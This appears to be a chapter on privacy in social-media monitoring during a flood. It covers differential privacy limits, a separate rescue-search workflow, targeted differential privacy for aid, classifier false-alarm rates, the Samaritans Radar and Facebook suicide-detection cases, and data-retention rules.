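Differential privacy limits how much one account can change a result, but one plea for rescue should determine whether an address appears on the control room's list. Suppose the list had to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1, and had to include the bakery at 12 Mill Lane at least 90% of the time when the baker posts a plea. The chance of omitting the bakery would then be at most 10% with the plea and at most 2.7 times that, or 27%, without it. The list would therefore have to include the bakery at least 73% of the time even if the baker had posted nothing.

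The same would apply to every other address, and crews would spend the night visiting people who hadn't asked for help. A smaller ε would make this worse. The control room has to protect the baker instead by limiting who sees the plea, what they may do with it and how long they keep it.

### Two tracks for the flood

The health office and the control room should run separate systems. In the health office's planning system, software flags accounts, counts them by district and deletes the posts and labels. Staff who place counselling teams see exact totals, which the office could produce within the responders' three-hour limit. The public sees a map, updated once a day, with noise added to the totals. If the office published noisy totals every three hours under the same privacy budget of ε = 1 for the whole flood, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 38 accounts even if it were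 Gaussian, which is too much for a district with 32 flagged accounts.

The rescue track starts with what people ask for, not with how the classifier thinks they feel:

1. **Search.** Software looks for phrases such as "trapped", "need a boat" and "out of insulin", and for posts that tag the control room. It doesn't use distress labels.
2. **Read.** A trained person reads each match and discards it unless someone needs help.
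3. **Record.** Staff note the place, the need, the number of people, any contact details and a link to the post. They don't download the author's older posts.
4. **Check.** They look for an emergency call about the same address and try to reach the author. If the danger is plausible, the boat doesn't wait for a reply.
5. **Send.** The crew gets the details of its own cases and no others.
6. **Close.** Once the crew reports back, the software masks the personal details and starts the countdown to deletion.

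The software logs who opened each record, when and for what reason. FEMA's "in extremis" exception, described earlier, follows similar reasoning.

This design will miss people who don't ask for help. The baker's post, "third night upstairs and the water isn't moving", contains no request, although the baker may well be stuck. The control room could add phrases that describe physical danger, such as "stuck upstairs", but its staff would then read more posts from people who are safe. If the total for district 9 is unusually high or suddenly drops, the control room can also send a patrol boat to check every house on Mill Lane without anyone looking up an account.

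An explicit statement that someone intends to kill themselves also belongs on the rescue track, but should go to a crisis counsellor rather than a boat crew. If an analyst on the planning track reads a plea for help while checking the classifier's mistakes, they should forward that post and log the reason. No one on the rescue track should be able to search the planning data.

### Targeted differential privacy for aid

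Some decisions about individuals, such as who should get a cash grant after the flood, are less urgent than a rescue. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024) adapts differential privacy for these decisions. In this setting, a phone company holds numbers about each customer, such as how many calls they make at night. It gives an aid programme an altered version of these numbers, which the programme uses to predict who is poor.

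Ordinary differential privacy has to hide any change to one person's row, even a change from a rich person's data to a poor person's, so the programme can't tell the two apart. Kohli and Blumenstock add a distance, B, and require the guarantee only for changes no larger than B. Because they scale the rows so that no two can be more than 2 apart, B = 2 gives ordinary differential privacy. With a smaller B, the programme can distinguish people whose data differ greatly, but it learns little about the exact values of people with similar data.

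They also proved an upper limit on B. Suppose the programme wants a 99% chance that using the altered data won't change whether someone qualifies. The chance of getting aid must then fall from at least 99% for a clearly poor customer to at most 1% for a clearly rich one, a factor of at least 99. With ε = 1, each step of size B can change a probability by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so at least five steps are needed (e⁴ ≈ 55, but e⁵ ≈ 148). Since the rows are at most 2 apart, B can be no larger than 2/5, or 0.4. A real programme may need a smaller B.

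Their algorithm alters the rows by mapping them at random into a space with 10,000 dimensions and adding noise there. It then maps them back using a noisy summary of how the original measurements vary together, so similar customers tend to stay similar.

Kohli and Blumenstock tested the method on data from Novissi, a programme in Togo that used phone records to choose who would receive cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained their model on about 4,200 people whose spending was known from a survey, and scaled the results to 4.95 million adults. With ordinary differential privacy, the programme would have wrongly excluded about 115,000 more poor people than with the original data. With B = 0.25, the increase was about 2,000, while protection against attempts to single out one person's data was only 12.6% lower than with ordinary differential privacy.

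Protection was much weaker against another attack, in which the attacker tried to tell likely values in someone's data from unlikely ones. The protection score was 6.7% with B = 0.25 and 83.5% with ordinary differential privacy. The total ε in the experiments was also between 2.5 and 4, a fairly loose limit even for people with similar data. In a second test, on a Nigerian lender's data, B = 0.1 reduced relative profit by 12%.

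This looks like a good trade-off for a grant programme that already holds such data. It would be a poor way to share distress labels, because the method deliberately lets the recipient distinguish people who differ a lot, and the baker would want to hide the difference between a calm person and a despairing one. It can't help a boat crew either, since a slightly altered address would send them to someone else's house.

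### How often an alert is right

Suppose the control room ignored the two-track design and used a classifier to find everyone in acute danger. Of the 12,000 accounts, 120 belong to people in such danger. The classifier flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | In acute danger | Not in acute danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 594 | 690 |
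| Not flagged | 24 | 11,286 | 11,310 |
| Total | 120 | 11,880 | 12,000 |

Only 96 of the 690 alerts, about one in seven, are correct. The classifier classifies 95% of accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99%.

The alerts are still useful. A flagged account is 14 times as likely as an average one to belong to someone in danger, and staff could review the 690 flagged accounts, rather than all 12,000, in 23 hours at two minutes each. If reviewers recognised 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 116 alerts would remain, and about three-quarters would be right. But the classifier and reviewers together would miss 34 of the 120 people in danger, and strangers would examine the accounts of 594 people who were safe.

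The result depends heavily on how rare the danger is and how often the software raises a false alarm:

| People in danger | Specificity | Real cases found | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95% | 96 | 594 | 14% |
| 120 | 99% | 96 | 119 | 45% |
| 12 | 95% | About 10 | 599 | 2% |
| 12 | 99% | About 10 | 120 | 7% |

Running the classifier every day increases the number of people wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 5% of people who were not in danger each day, and its mistakes were independent from day to day, about 40% of them would be flagged at least once in ten days (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). In practice, it would probably misjudge the same people repeatedly, such as those who write in a dialect it misreads. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but some would be flagged nearly every day.

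### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014, the British charity Samaritans released Radar, an app for ordinary Twitter users. According to Samaritans, Radar searched tweets for words and phrases suggesting that someone was struggling to cope. It then emailed a link to the tweet and advice on offering support to any user who had signed up to monitor that account. The charity suspended Radar after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015.

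Digiday reported that about 3,000 people had signed up within days of the launch, and that the app monitored more than 1.6 million accounts through them. Nobody told the people being monitored or asked their permission. Digiday also cited a report in The Register that only 4% of the flagged tweets were genuine. The flood classifier would get roughly the same result if one account in 400 belonged to someone in danger, so software doesn't have to be especially bad to produce such a low figure.

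Correct alerts could also be dangerous. A petition quoted in the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* warned that stalkers and bullies could use Radar to find out when their targets were most vulnerable. A more accurate app would have been more useful to them. Some people also feared that users would censor their tweets and lose the support they had found on Twitter.

In a letter published in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the UK's data protection regulator disagreed with Samaritans' claim on its website that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". It found that Radar had processed personal data, probably including health data, and had stored a count of flags against individual accounts. The regulator argued that an email from Samaritans carried more weight than the original tweet, and that many people would have been flagged when they weren't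 in distress. It also noted that most of the app's testers were connected to the project. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law, although it knew of no complaint indicating that anyone had suffered damage.

The health office could easily repeat this mistake by letting residents subscribe to alerts about their relatives. Alerts about individuals should go only to trained staff who have a duty to respond and who leave a record each time they open an alert.

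### Suicide detection on Facebook

Facebook's *Under the hood* describes training a classifier on posts that friends and family had reported, together with the decisions of trained reviewers. The software found possible cases, and reviewers inside the company decided whether a post expressed suicidal thoughts.

The early models overwhelmed that process. Facebook (2018) explained that they flagged remarks such as "I have so much homework I want to kill myself" as real distress, and caught too many harmless posts to be a useful filter. There were also relatively few real examples to train them on. A large platform needs very high specificity. If 100 posts in a million expressed suicidal intent, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million posts, and only about one alert in 600 would be correct.

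Human review reduces false alarms, but the response can still cause harm. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law review article, lists possible harms that include unnecessary confinement, violent encounters with police and an increased risk of suicide. These are risks rather than measured outcomes, but they are a good reason to begin with a private message or a call from a counsellor when the evidence is uncertain, and to send someone to the person's home only when there is a specific sign of immediate danger.

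Facebook's two descriptions date from 2018, and a control room shouldn't assume that any platform works the same way in 2026. Before the flood season, the control room should ask each platform what its software looks for, who reviews the alerts and whether the platform would pass an urgent case to local services. It also needs a contact at each platform who will answer at night. Without an agreement on these points, it should plan as though the platform will forward nothing.

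### Comparing the safeguards

The table compares the four technical safeguards as the health office might use them. The error figures come from the earlier calculations, and the delays and costs are rough estimates for the invented flood.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Error it adds | Delay | Cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Names, addresses and numbers in stored copies | None in the totals, if the classifier runs first | Minutes | Software, and testers before any release | Someone searches for the sourdough starter and finds the baker |
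| District totals | The posts, and most people's labels | None beyond the classifier's own mistakes | Hours to a day | Low | A total of one in a small district reveals a label |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 for the flood | Each account's effect on the public map | Standard deviation of 14 per district per day | A day | A specialist to set and test the noise | A district with six distressed accounts appears to have none |
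| On-device inference, with noisy answers at ε = 1 a day | Drafts, private messages and true labels | Standard deviation of 21 with 480 phones | A day, after months of preparation | An app, repeated testing and help from phone or platform companies | Few people take part, or an update changes what the software looks for |

For this flood, the office should strip identifiers as soon as the software has worked out the district, count the accounts, delete everything except the counts, and then add noise to the public map. On-device inference isn't worth the preparation, because the posts are already public and a district has too few phones. It would be a better choice for a later project that used private messages or diaries, which the office should never collect in readable form.

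If the office can afford only one safeguard, it should publish only the single regional total described earlier and keep the district map for its own staff. This costs almost nothing, but the office would have to tell charities and residents directly where it was sending counsellors.

### Rules for running the system

The health office and control room should agree on who can access the data and when to delete it before the river rises. The periods below are suggestions, and national law may require different ones.

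| Data | Who can open it | When it is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and labels used for the totals | The software, and two analysts if it breaks | Unflagged posts each night; flagged posts and all labels once the day's total is ready |
| Sample for checking mistakes | The same two analysts | After 30 days |
| Exact district totals | Staff who place counselling teams | After the review of the flood |
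| Rescue records | Control room staff on shift; each crew sees its own cases | 72 hours after the case closes |
| Opt-out list | One administrator | When the person withdraws the objection or the system shuts down |
| Access log | An auditor from outside both organisations | After a year |

If the law requires a permanent record of each rescue, the control room can keep the time, the type of need and the outcome without the post or username. Emergency managers told the Slándáil project that they wanted it to be clear who was responsible for decisions in case of an investigation, so each record should name the person who decided whether to send a crew.

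Collection should end automatically after three days unless a named official renews it in writing and gives a reason. The rescue search can stop once the emergency lines are coping and no cases remain open. The health office may have reason to continue for longer, because grief can outlast the flood, but it should have to justify that separately. A police request for names isn't a reason to extend either search. The organisations' lawyers should handle such requests, and the answer should be recorded in the log.

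**How staff correct errors.** If a crew goes to the wrong house, the control room should send the corrected address to everyone who received the first one. If a counsellor contacts someone by mistake, that person should get an explanation and a simple way to have the record erased. Published totals should stay as they are, because comparing the old and new figures can reveal one person's label. If the classifier misreads a dialect, the office should correct the software and add a warning to the earlier maps.

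Each week, the auditor should look for rescue records that someone opened without an active case, exported files, and searches of the planning data by username. To test deletion, the auditor can place an invented post in the system on the first day and later try to recover it, including from the backups. The auditor should also estimate how many pleas the rescue search missed in each language by reading a random sample of the posts it discarded.

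The control room should also publish how many rescues began with a post, and how many of the people rescued this way had already got through by phone. If nearly all of them had, the control room would have little reason to search residents' posts in the next flood.
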